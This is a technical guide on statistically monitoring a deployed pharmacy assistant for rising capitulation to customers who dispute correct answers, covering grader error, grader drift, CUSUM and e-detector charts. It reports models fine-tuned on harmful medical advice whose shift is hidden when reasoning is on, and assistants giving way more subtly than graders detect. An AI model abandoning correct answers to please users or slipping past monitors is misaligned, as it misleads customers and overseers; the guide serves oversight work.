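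In the null test, each version of a model answered every probe twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The measured difference on the main set was typically about 3 percentage points. Across 40 versions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice, as often as expected by chance.

Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the training data contains. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

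The instrument's resolution is the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, or about 2.8 standard errors. On the main probes, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, when roughly 95% of its answers were acceptable. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers varied more. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. Kaplan reports a "no change" result as a range of changes that the test could have missed. Readings of the same model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so the smallest differences are meaningful only between readings taken on the same server.

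None of the main experiments measured deference to pushback. An earlier trial did test whether the model "holds a correct answer under pushback", but it had only about 25 probes for each of seven tendencies, so it could have detected only a large shift. In that trial, harmful training lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points while the overall score barely moved, which is another reason to keep separate charts.

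The pharmacy chain can use the same procedure during the reference period, running the 200 probes twice each morning to see how far apart the results are. The second run also makes the baseline more reliable. In a pilot for Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an unusually good or bad reference answer distorted the scores of all the versions compared with it. Averaging two reference answers cut the resulting correlation between scores from 0.49 to 0.12.

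The chain probably can't fine-tune its provider's model, but it can create a known increase in deference by using a second system prompt that tells the assistant to agree with customers. Suppose the agreeable version abandons 60% of its right answers and the normal one 10%. If the chain secretly sends a tenth of the probes to the agreeable version, the expected rate of abandoned answers rises to 15%. Staff can then see whether the grader detects the increase and how long the chart takes to raise an alarm.

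By Kaplan's definition, one day's 200 probes can resolve a change of about 6 points from a well-measured baseline. Comparing two months of 6,000 probes each can resolve a change of about 1.5 points, if server conditions don't shift between them. Both figures apply only to these 200 questions, and asking them more often does not show how the assistant would respond to other questions.

### When reasoning hides a change

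Kaplan's most surprising result came from switching off Qwen's reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers to the main probes changed, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

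With reasoning on, the model whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice looked unchanged to within about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. On medical questions held back from training, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. Measurements of its internal activations also showed that most of the change had already happened.

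Even very little reasoning hid most of the shift. A budget of 256 tokens, which often cut the model off before it had finished, reduced the 75% model's shift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots also seemed to hide some of the shift, though that result is less certain. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model was not reaching a bad conclusion and then covering it up. Kaplan suggests that training without reasoning mostly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning gave its original safety training a chance to take effect.

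It is not known whether reasoning hides growing deference in the same way, or whether it does so in larger commercial models. The possibility matters because operators change how much a model reasons, as Anthropic did with its coding assistant, and a pharmacy chain might lower the reasoning level to save money. If an earlier update had made the model more deferential without affecting its reasoned answers, capitulation could jump on the day the chain lowered the level, and that change would look like the whole cause. The chain should run its daily probes at the reasoning level its customers get. It should also run a smaller set with reasoning off or at its lowest level, and plot those results on a separate chart.

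### How grader errors shrink a real change

The grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real capitulations that it labels as such, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unlabelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the rate that such a grader reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

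A grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of conversations when the true capitulation rate is 10%. More than a third of the flagged conversations are not capitulations. If the true rate rises to 16%, the grader flags 17.0%. The measured rate rises by 4.5 points instead of 6 because every change in the true rate is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here.

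Kaplan argues that a grader's mistakes cancel out when the same grader scores a model before and after a change, but this holds only if the model's behaviour stays the same. If it changes, the grader understates the difference. Kaplan's grader for medical advice recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful and passed all the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 points would have appeared as 7.7. Kaplan also found that a better grader would barely improve precision, but that finding concerns consistency. The main grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored a reply twice, and a grader that consistent can still miss the same capitulations every time.

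In the example, grader error also makes the rise harder to distinguish from daily noise. With 200 conversations, a perfect grader would measure a rise of 6 points, or 2.8 standard errors, while the imperfect one measures 4.5 points, or only 1.9. The chain would need more than twice as many conversations to get back to 2.8.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

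true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 12.5%, the correction gives 7.5%/0.75 = 10%. The absolute limit of 12% requires this correction, because the uncorrected rate would appear to exceed it. The correction does not help the alarm chart, because dividing by 0.75 enlarges the noise and the change by the same factor. The chain can therefore chart the grader's raw rate and correct only the monthly average.

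*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples. A random sample of 200 of the chain's transcripts would contain only about 20 capitulations, so a sensitivity estimate of 0.80 would have a standard error of 0.09. The chain needs more capitulations, and it can produce some with the agreeable system prompt from the dose test.

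The correction cannot make up for a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in commercial use that recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. With a grader like that, a measured rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

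### When the grader itself changes

A grader is usually a language model too, and its provider can update it. Suppose the new version catches more capitulations but also wrongly flags more replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92. If the true rate is still 10%, the reported rate rises from 12.5% to 16.2%, and the chart shows growing deference even though the assistant has not changed.

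A newer grader may be stricter or more lenient than the version it replaces. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, while the new Gemma was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the size and direction of the shift also varied in essay grading, even within one model family.

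The remedy is to keep a fixed set of old transcripts and grade them again at regular intervals. The transcripts cannot change, so a lasting change in their labels must come from the grader. Suppose the chain keeps 100 capitulations and 100 other replies, all labelled by people. The old grader would flag 80 of the capitulations and 5 of the other replies, for a total of 85, while the new one would flag 90 and 8, for a total of 98. A grader as consistent as Kaplan's would change only about three of the 200 labels on a second pass, so an increase of 13 would stand out.

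In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this idea on two real changes to a grader. The first was a switch to a different Gemini version, which moved average scores on most criteria by 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 frozen examples and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 examples and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

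The second change was a stricter grading prompt, which made the product appear to get worse. On the first dataset, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In the other ten, the product alarm went off too long before the frozen examples showed that the grader had changed. The chain can avoid most of this delay by regrading the whole set each morning, before it grades the new probes. The check needs its own sequential threshold. On the first dataset, when Li ran an ordinary 5% test on the regraded examples after every observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

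The chain's next step depends on how the labels changed. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scale if scores have shifted but kept their order, rescoring everything if the order has changed, and rejecting the new grader if it no longer distinguishes good from bad. For yes-or-no labels, the safest course is to regrade all the transcripts from the reference period and calculate a new baseline, which is possible only if the chain has kept those transcripts. If the grader has downloadable weights, the chain can avoid such changes by running the same version for as long as it likes.

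If the assistant starts to capitulate in ways the grader doesn't recognise, a frozen set won't reveal the problem, because the grader itself hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on each. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's sensitivity as 0.871 and its specificity as 0.968 on a labelled sample, and likewise had to assume that both held for all 65,704 pairs it then classified.

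If that assumption fails, the chain could miss the change it is looking for. Suppose an update raises the true capitulation rate from 10% to 16%, but also makes the assistant give way more subtly, so the grader's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The reported rate is then 12.2%, slightly below the old 12.5%. Regrading the frozen transcripts would not reveal the drop in sensitivity, because they contain only the old style of capitulation. The chain would find the problem only by having people label a fresh sample after each major release.

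## Running the chart: CUSUM and methods that assume less

The pharmacy chain has a baseline and a tested grader, but it still needs a rule for deciding when the results indicate a change. In this section's example, the chain grades 700 real conversations a week, one per customer, or about 100 a day. In each, the customer disputes a correct answer. As in the charts for single customers, the illustrative capitulation rate is 18%, and the chain wants to detect a rise to 24%.

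### The CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes

Every graded conversation is a small piece of evidence about the rate. A capitulation is 0.24/0.18 = 1.333 times as likely if the rate has risen to 24% as it is at the baseline. Any other outcome is 0.76/0.82 = 0.927 times as likely. To combine independent conversations, the chain could multiply these ratios, but it is easier to add their natural logarithms. The logarithm is the weight *w* of the conversation:

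capitulation: *w* = ln(0.24/0.18) = +0.288

no capitulation: *w* = ln(0.76/0.82) = −0.076

CUSUM adds each weight to a running total and replaces any negative total with zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ), starting from *S*₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Ten conversations might go like this:

| Conversation | Capitulated? | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
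| 1 | No | −0.076 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.288 | 0.288 |
| 3 | No | −0.076 | 0.212 |
| 4 | No | −0.076 | 0.136 |
| 5 | No | −0.076 | 0.060 |
| 6 | No | −0.076 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | +0.288 | 0.288 |
| 8 | Yes | +0.288 | 0.576 |
| 9 | No | −0.076 | 0.500 |
| 10 | Yes | +0.288 | 0.788 |

The final total comes entirely from the last four conversations. Since *e* to the power 0.788 is about 2.2, those four outcomes are about 2.2 times as likely at a rate of 24% as at 18%, which is weak evidence for the higher rate. With the threshold of 11.5 used below, even an unbroken run of capitulations would take 40 conversations to cause an alarm.

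Without the reset to zero, the total would fall by about 10.5 for every 1,000 conversations while conversations stay at the baseline rate. After months of this, the total would have to recover the whole fall before the chart could show a rise. The reset also removes the need to guess when the change began. *Quickest Change Detection* shows that the CUSUM total always equals the sum of the weights since whichever starting point makes that sum largest.

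### How often the chart gives false alarms

A betting game explains how the threshold controls false alarms. Before each conversation, a new gambler arrives with $1 and bets it all that the rate has risen to 24%. Every gambler keeps betting all their money on each later conversation. A capitulation multiplies each gambler's money by 1.333, and any other outcome multiplies it by 0.927. If the rate is still 18%, the average multiplier is 0.18 × 1.333 + 0.82 × 0.927 = 1, so the bets are fair. After 500 conversations, the gamblers have brought in $500, and on average they still hold $500 between them.

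The Shiryaev–Roberts chart tracks this combined fortune:

*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁) × *L*ₜ, starting from *R*₀ = 0

Here *L* is the multiplier, either 1.333 or 0.927. In the ten conversations above, *R* reaches 17.9, compared with an average of 10 when nothing has changed.

Suppose the alarm goes off when *R* reaches 100,000. In a fair game, the gamblers' average fortune at the alarm equals the average amount they have brought in, which is $1 per conversation. Their fortune at the alarm is at least $100,000, so the average run length is at least 100,000 conversations. It is also at most about 133,000, because *R* was below 100,000 just before the alarm and a single capitulation raises *R* by only a third.

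A Shiryaev–Roberts chart adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point of the change, while CUSUM uses only the largest, which is *e* to the power *S*. The largest can't exceed the sum, so CUSUM with threshold *h* never alarms before a Shiryaev–Roberts chart with threshold *e*ʰ. That chart runs for an average of at least *e*ʰ conversations before a false alarm, so CUSUM does too. This minimum is about 98,700 conversations for *h* = 11.5 and just above 100,000 for *h* = 11.52. At 700 conversations a week, 100,000 take about two years and nine months.

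### How long detection takes

After the rate rises to 24%, each conversation adds on average

*K* = 0.24 × ln(0.24/0.18) + 0.76 × ln(0.76/0.82) = 0.0113

to the CUSUM total. Statisticians call *K* the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. Dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate detection delay:

delay ≈ *h*/*K* = 11.5/0.0113 ≈ 1,020 conversations

The chain would therefore need about ten days. This calculation assumes the total is zero when the change occurs, which *Quickest Change Detection* shows is the worst case. A total already above zero is closer to the threshold.

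The bound on false alarms is very loose for CUSUM. Under a standard approximation that treats the running total as a continuous random path, the true average run length at *h* = 11.5 is closer to ten million conversations. A threshold just under 7 would give a true average run length of 100,000 and cut the delay to about 530 conversations. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart with a threshold of 100,000 has a delay of roughly 580 conversations and needs no such tuning. The next section sets the threshold by weighing false alarms against delay, so 11.5 is only a cautious example here.

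Lowering the threshold detects a change sooner but raises the risk of a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the rise after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm long before the change.

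### EWMA and slow ramps

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, smooths the daily rate instead of adding up likelihoods:

*Z*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*Z*ₜ₋₁

Here *x* is the day's capitulation rate, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old data lose weight. With λ = 0.1, today's rate gets a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the day before's 8.1%. The chart starts at the baseline. *Z* is easy to explain to staff because it is a capitulation rate.

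With 100 conversations a day, the standard error of the daily rate is 3.8 percentage points at the 18% baseline. An EWMA with λ = 0.1 reduces the standard error to 0.9 points. If the daily rates are roughly normal, an upper limit of 20.5%, about 2.8 of these smaller standard errors above the baseline, gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, which is an average run length of 100,000 conversations. The EWMA then detects a jump to 24% in about five days, much like a CUSUM tuned to the same average run length.

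The charts differ more on a slow ramp. If the rate rises from 18% by 0.05 percentage points a day, and we ignore chance variation, which tends to bring alarms forward, the EWMA lags the true rate by less than half a point and crosses its limit around day 59. The tuned CUSUM, designed for 24%, crosses its limit around day 85 because its total starts to climb only once the rate passes 20.9%, where the positive and negative weights balance.

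The delay comes from this CUSUM's design and is easy to reduce. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 21%, with the same average run length, starts to climb at 19.5% and reaches its threshold around day 64. It detects a sudden jump to 24% only slightly later, after about 610 conversations instead of 530. If the chain expects gradual growth, for example through memory, it should design its CUSUM for a smaller rise than the one it fears, or use an EWMA with a small λ. Larger values of λ respond faster to big jumps but are less sensitive to small ones.

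### Rises of unknown size

The chain doesn't know how far capitulation will rise, and a chart designed for the wrong rate can be slow. The next table gives approximate detection delays, measured in conversations, using the cautious threshold. The last column averages five charts, one designed for each rate in the table.

| True rate after the change | CUSUM designed for 24% | CUSUM designed for the true rate | Average of five charts |
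|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 30,000 | 8,700 | 9,900 |
| 22% | 2,900 | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| 24% | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,160 |
| 30% | 350 | 270 | 310 |
| 50% | 110 | 44 | 50 |

At 20%, the 24% chart still drifts downwards, and only a long run of chance capitulations can trigger it. At 50%, it is slow because it gives each capitulation too little weight.

In betting terms, averaging means that each new gambler splits the dollar equally between five strategies. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, prove that such an average keeps the guarantee on false alarms. The guarantee requires averaging the fortunes (*e* to the power *S* for each CUSUM), not the totals *S*. The best strategy starts with only 20 cents, so it has to grow five times as much as it would alone. This adds ln 5 = 1.6 to the threshold of 11.5, and about 14% to the delay. In return, the chart comes close to the best possible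 choice for every rate in the table.

Another approach, the generalised likelihood ratio, estimates the new rate from the data and uses that estimate in the formula for the weights. It works well in many applications, but it has to re-examine all the earlier data after every observation, and the simple guarantee above does not apply to it.

### What the classical theorems prove

Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 without proving that it was the best rule. In 1971, Gary Lorden compared rules with the same average run length by their average delay in the worst case, meaning the worst possible time for the change and the most misleading data before it. He proved that, by this standard, CUSUM's delay approaches the best achievable as false alarms become very rare. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for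 any average run length.

The Shiryaev–Roberts chart is optimal by a different standard. It has the shortest average delay if the change comes after a very long time and staff have restarted the chart after each false alarm until then. These conditions fit a product that usually runs for years without a real change. The two charts otherwise perform similarly. For both, a tenfold increase in average run length eventually adds only about ln 10/*K*, or 204 conversations, to the delay in the example.

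These results assume that the observations are independent and switch instantly from one known distribution to another. None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold for the chain. The table above shows the effect of not knowing the new rate, but errors in the other assumptions can be more damaging, because they increase false alarms.

If the true baseline were 19% instead of 18%, a tuned CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 100,000 conversations would give one about every 20,000. Correlation between conversations also makes false alarms more frequent. If each customer contributed five conversations close together, with the design effect of 1.8 calculated earlier, the average run length would fall to roughly 7,000. With the cautious threshold of 11.5, it would stay around or above 100,000 in both cases. The slack in the CUSUM bound therefore gives some protection against errors in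 the model.

Weights and thresholds are also specific to the system they were set for. Şenol developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM on one measure of reasoning quality detected only 6 of 18 scheduled declines in Llama and 1 of 18 in Gemma. In another part of the study, dialogues meant to show normal behaviour deteriorated on their own, so there was no stable baseline.

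Theoretical delays can also be shorter than those seen in practice. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the moment a model starts making things up within an answer as the change point. The shortest delay possible in theory is about 1.3 tokens for a 1% false alarm rate. A CUSUM with learned weights took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, while a simple token-by-token detector took 31.

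Xie suggests looking for changes in the distribution of each score given everything that came before it, instead of treating the scores as independent. This idea also makes the betting argument work for a much wider range of data.

### Charts built from bets

The gamblers' game requires only that the bets don't favour the gamblers while the assistant is behaving acceptably. The conversations don't have to be independent, and the capitulation rate doesn't have to be constant. If the rate on a good day is 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.333 + 0.85 × 0.927 = 0.988, so the gamblers lose money on average. Their fortune grows no faster than before, so the average run length is still at least 100,000.

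Shin and colleagues turn this observation into a general method. An e-detector is a quantity *M*, never negative and calculated from the data so far, that satisfies

E(*M* at time τ) ≤ E(τ)

under every acceptable pattern of behaviour. E stands for the expected value, and τ is the time at which any stopping rule ends the monitoring. An alarm at *M* ≥ *A* then has an average run length of at least *A*, for the same reason as in the gamblers' game. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is one e-detector, and the exponential of CUSUM is another. Lorden used a related device, starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them rejects the baseline.

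The advantage is greatest when the data don't follow a simple distribution. Suppose the chain grades severity, scoring 0 if the assistant keeps its answer, 0.5 if it withdraws the answer and 1 if it reverses it. The chain accepts an average severity of at most *m* = 0.15. The gamblers can bet with the multiplier

*L* = 1 + λ(*X*/*m* − 1)

where *X* is the score and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at risk. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the EWMA.) With λ = 0.07, a kept answer multiplies a gambler's money by 0.93, a withdrawal by 1.16 and a reversal by 1.40. If the average severity is exactly 0.15, the average multiplier is 1, whatever the mix of withdrawals and reversals. If it is lower, the gamblers lose money. The chart then follows the same recursion as before:

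*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × *L*ₜ

Setting the alarm threshold at 100,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 100,000 for any scores between 0 and 1, provided that the expected score, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 0.15 while the assistant is acceptable. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution of scores or their variance.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the points difference in games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied with injuries and the season. They required at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts version detected the team's improvement on 10 March 2015, during the season after LeBron James returned. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, did not detect it until 6 February 2016. The Shiryaev–Roberts version is the better choice when a chart uses the general threshold without tuning,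 because it tracks the gamblers' combined fortune, which is never smaller than the richest gambler's fortune that CUSUM tracks.

A rule can meet a requirement on its average run length and still concentrate its false alarms near the start, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. E-detectors also limit these early false alarms. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) give *m*/*A* as an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations. With a threshold of *A* = 100,000, the chain has at most a 0.7% chance of a false alarm in its first week and 36% in its first year.

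### The condition that still has to hold

Repeat customers are still a problem for e-detectors. A gambler who knows that the assistant recently gave in to a customer has a favourable bet when that customer returns, so the guarantee fails.

Random sampling largely restores it. If the chain draws each conversation at random from a large pool of customers, the earlier results are little help in predicting which customer comes next, so the chance of a capitulation is close to the rate in the whole pool. The limit of one conversation per customer each week also helps, though regular customers would still create some dependence over the months.

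The pool's rate must not exceed the ceiling in any normal week, not just on average over the year. If the rate normally reaches 20% on busy weekends, the chain has to set the ceiling at 20% or adjust the weights to the mix of conversations, as a later section describes. A higher ceiling slows detection. At a true rate of 24%, raising the ceiling to 20% reduces the evidence from each conversation from 0.0113 to 0.0048 and increases the approximate delay from 1,020 conversations to 2,400.

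A baseline estimated from too little data has the same effect. If the chain is unsure whether its true rate was 17% or 19%, a safe ceiling has to be at least 19%. Saha and Ramdas developed e-detectors that need no stated baseline and instead test whether any single distribution could explain all the data. Such a chart can detect a change in either direction, but not a rate that was already too high when monitoring began. It suits a new product with no reference period better than it suits the pharmacy chain.

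### What the generality costs in delay

The severity chart allows a direct comparison of detection delays under stronger and weaker assumptions. Suppose the assistant normally reverses 12% of answers and withdraws 6%, for an average severity of 0.15. After an update it reverses 16% and withdraws 8%, so capitulation has again risen from 18% to 24%. A CUSUM designed using all these figures would gain 0.0113 per conversation. The severity bets, which assume only a limit on the average severity, gain 0.0104 on the log scale. For an average run length of 100,000, the delay is about 1,020 conversations with the CUSUM and 1,110 with the bets.

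The delay is only about 9% longer partly because λ = 0.07 is close to the best choice for this change. In practice, the chain would split its money across several values of λ, which adds a little more delay, as with the five charts above. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that no method that assumes so little can do fundamentally better as false alarms become very rare, and that an e-detector can achieve this limit.

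Simulations by Shin and colleagues also suggest that the extra protection slows detection only modestly. They generated yes-or-no outcomes whose rate jumped from 50% to 60%, with a target average run length of 500. In the worst case, a CUSUM with an exact threshold, set to the true new rate, took 91 observations on average to detect the change, and a generalised likelihood ratio chart took 124. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector was given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new rate, and its worst-case average fell between those two figures. It often detected late changes faster than the CUSUM did. The outcomes were independent, so the simulations measure the delay added by the extra protection but don't test that protection on dependent data.

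*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) found similar evidence when it monitored how often a system built on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B missed the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Its betting-style monitor detected harmful changes as often as CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts that were given the true new rate, except when the new miss rate was close to the permitted 10%. Small excesses are hard for any monitor to detect, and harder for one that has to allow for many possible rates.

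Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, however long the chart runs. This stronger guarantee makes detection slower. In the gamblers' game, it means that all the gamblers together can bring in only $1, so later arrivals get less and less. Saha and Ramdas show that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. After 50,000 uneventful conversations, that logarithm alone would add 10.8/0.0113, or about 960 conversations, to the chain's delay. For a product that should run for years, aiming for a long average run length is usually more practical.

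### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

All these charts use the grader's labels without correcting them. People would make fewer mistakes but can't label 700 conversations a week. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of machine labels.

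Suppose the machine grader flags 23% of the week's 700 conversations. People also label a separate random sample of 100 and find 24 capitulations, while the machine flags 21 of the same 100. The combined estimate is

human rate + η × (machine rate on the 700 − machine rate on the 100)

or 24% + η × (23% − 21%). The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. With η = 0.68, the estimate is 25.4%. The human labels happened to come from a sample with slightly few machine flags, so the method adjusts their rate upwards.

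The machine's bias cancels out because it affects both machine rates equally on average. The estimate is therefore right on average even with a poor grader, as long as the human sample is random and the chain sets η from earlier weeks' data. A better grader makes the estimate more precise. For the grader described earlier (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95), the standard error falls from 4.3 percentage points with human labels alone to 3.0, the same reduction as doubling the number of human labels would give. The η of 0.68 is close to the best value for this grader.

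Zhang and colleagues then calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The bound stays valid however often staff check it. An alarm goes off when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance chosen in advance. If the true running average never exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee holds even if the rate varies from week to week, but it limits the probability of a false alarm rather than specifying an average run length.

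In their main test on a language model, Zhang and colleagues used one human-checked answer and 15 machine-labelled ones at each step, and allowed a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true running average passed the permitted level at step 280. Combining the two kinds of label raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for human-checked labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a better grader, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small 3-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on images, a method that used no true labels during monitoring never raised an alarm.

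The gain is modest partly because the combined estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, which requires wider bounds. The method is faster only if the machine labels reduce the scatter enough to offset the wider bounds.

For the pharmacy chain, the running average is the bigger drawback. Suppose the capitulation rate stays at 18% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 24%, and the chain tolerates a rise of three percentage points. The average since the start takes another 40 weeks to reach 21%, so even a perfect monitor of that average should not raise an alarm before then. A CUSUM would detect the same jump within a couple of weeks because it discards the earlier stable weeks.

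The running average better suits the absolute limits that the chain sets alongside its baseline, because those limits concern how many customers get wrong advice over a period. The chain could start a new average each quarter and allow each one a 5% chance of a false alarm, which adds up to at most 20% over a year. It would still need a CUSUM or an e-detector on the machine labels to catch a sudden rise partway through a quarter.

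## Setting the alarm threshold from costs

Lowering the threshold will make the pharmacy chain's chart signal sooner, but staff will then spend more time investigating false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a day's delay in detecting a real change, so the chain needs rough figures for both.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm at least wastes staff time, perhaps a day or two of reading transcripts, checking logs and rerunning probes. Acting on it does more harm, because returning to an earlier model loses the new one's improvements, and a hurried instruction to stand firm can make the assistant keep to a wrong answer when a customer correctly objects.

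False alarms also affect how people respond to later alarms, and most of the evidence for this comes from hospitals. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study of nurses in a children's hospital. Fewer than 1% of bedside alarms called for any action, and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. Those figures don't prove that false alarms slowed the nurses, but *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* cites psychology experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly.

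Removing useless alerts seems to help. One hospital described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gave clinicians an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new system more readily.

Staff may be particularly likely to ignore repeated alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeats about the same patient. It found no sign that they grew tired of a newly introduced alert over time. The chain should therefore combine alarms that probably have the same cause. If one model update sets off ten charts, staff should get one message.

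A single chart that gives a false alarm every few years is unlikely to cause alarm fatigue. Fatigue becomes a real danger if the chain runs many charts or gets its baseline wrong.

### What delay costs

Suppose the 100 conversations that the chain grades each day are a fifth of those in which customers dispute a correct answer. If the capitulation rate rises from 18% to 24%, the assistant abandons a correct answer with 30 more customers a day, or 0.3 per graded conversation. The chain decides that a false alarm is as bad as 150 of these extra capitulations, which is how many occur in five days at the higher rate.

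If a false alarm costs *C*_f = 1, then each graded conversation of delay costs *C*_d = 0.3/150 = 0.002. These figures are illustrative. A chain whose customers ask mostly about dangerous drug combinations would set *C*_d much higher.

The chain also needs a value for *v*, the chance that a real change begins at any given conversation. The value used here, 1/50,000, is a guess and amounts to about one change every 16 months. If the assistant gets a major update every ten weeks, as GPT-4o did, then roughly one update in seven makes it more deferential.

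### The threshold rule

With a CUSUM threshold of *h*, the guarantee from the previous section limits false alarms to about *e*⁻ʰ per conversation. The delay after a real change is about *h*/*K* conversations, where *K* is the average evidence each conversation adds after the change. The expected cost per conversation is therefore

*C*_f × *e*⁻ʰ + *v* × *C*_d × *h*/*K*

Raising *h* slightly reduces the first term at a rate of *C*_f × *e*⁻ʰ and increases the second at a rate of *v* × *C*_d/*K*. The total is smallest when these rates are equal, which gives

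*h* = ln(*C*_f × *K* / (*v* × *C*_d))

With *K* = 0.0113, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.0113/(0.00002 × 0.002) = 282,500, so *h* is about 12.6. The delay is about 1,110 conversations, or 11 days.

The idea goes back to Albert Shiryaev's work in the 1960s. As Halme and Koivunen explain, Shiryaev minimised the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. If an undetected change is equally likely to begin at every observation, the best rule raises an alarm once the probability that a change has already happened reaches a fixed level. The chain's version uses the number of false alarms per conversation instead of the probability of one, because the chart restarts after each false alarm.

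The formula is more useful for setting a target average run length than for setting the threshold directly. The *e*⁻ʰ limit is so loose for CUSUM that a threshold of 12.6 is needlessly high. Balancing the same costs using the actual false alarm rate still gives an average run length of about 282,500 conversations. By the approximation in the previous section, CUSUM reaches this at a threshold of about 8. Its delay is then only about 620 conversations, or six days. A simulation can set the threshold more precisely. For a Shiryaev–Roberts chart, the chain can use 282,500 as the threshold.

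With that run length, there would be between five and six real changes per false alarm, so about 85% of alarms would be real if the guess for *v* is right.

### How much the inputs matter

The last column of this table gives the delay for a CUSUM tuned to the target run length. The last two rows assume harm is proportional to the size of the rise.

| Assumption | Target run length | *h* from the formula | Delay at that *h* | Delay when tuned |
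|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 282,500 | 12.6 | 1,110 | 620 |
| False alarms cost ten times as much | 2.8 million | 14.9 | 1,310 | 820 |
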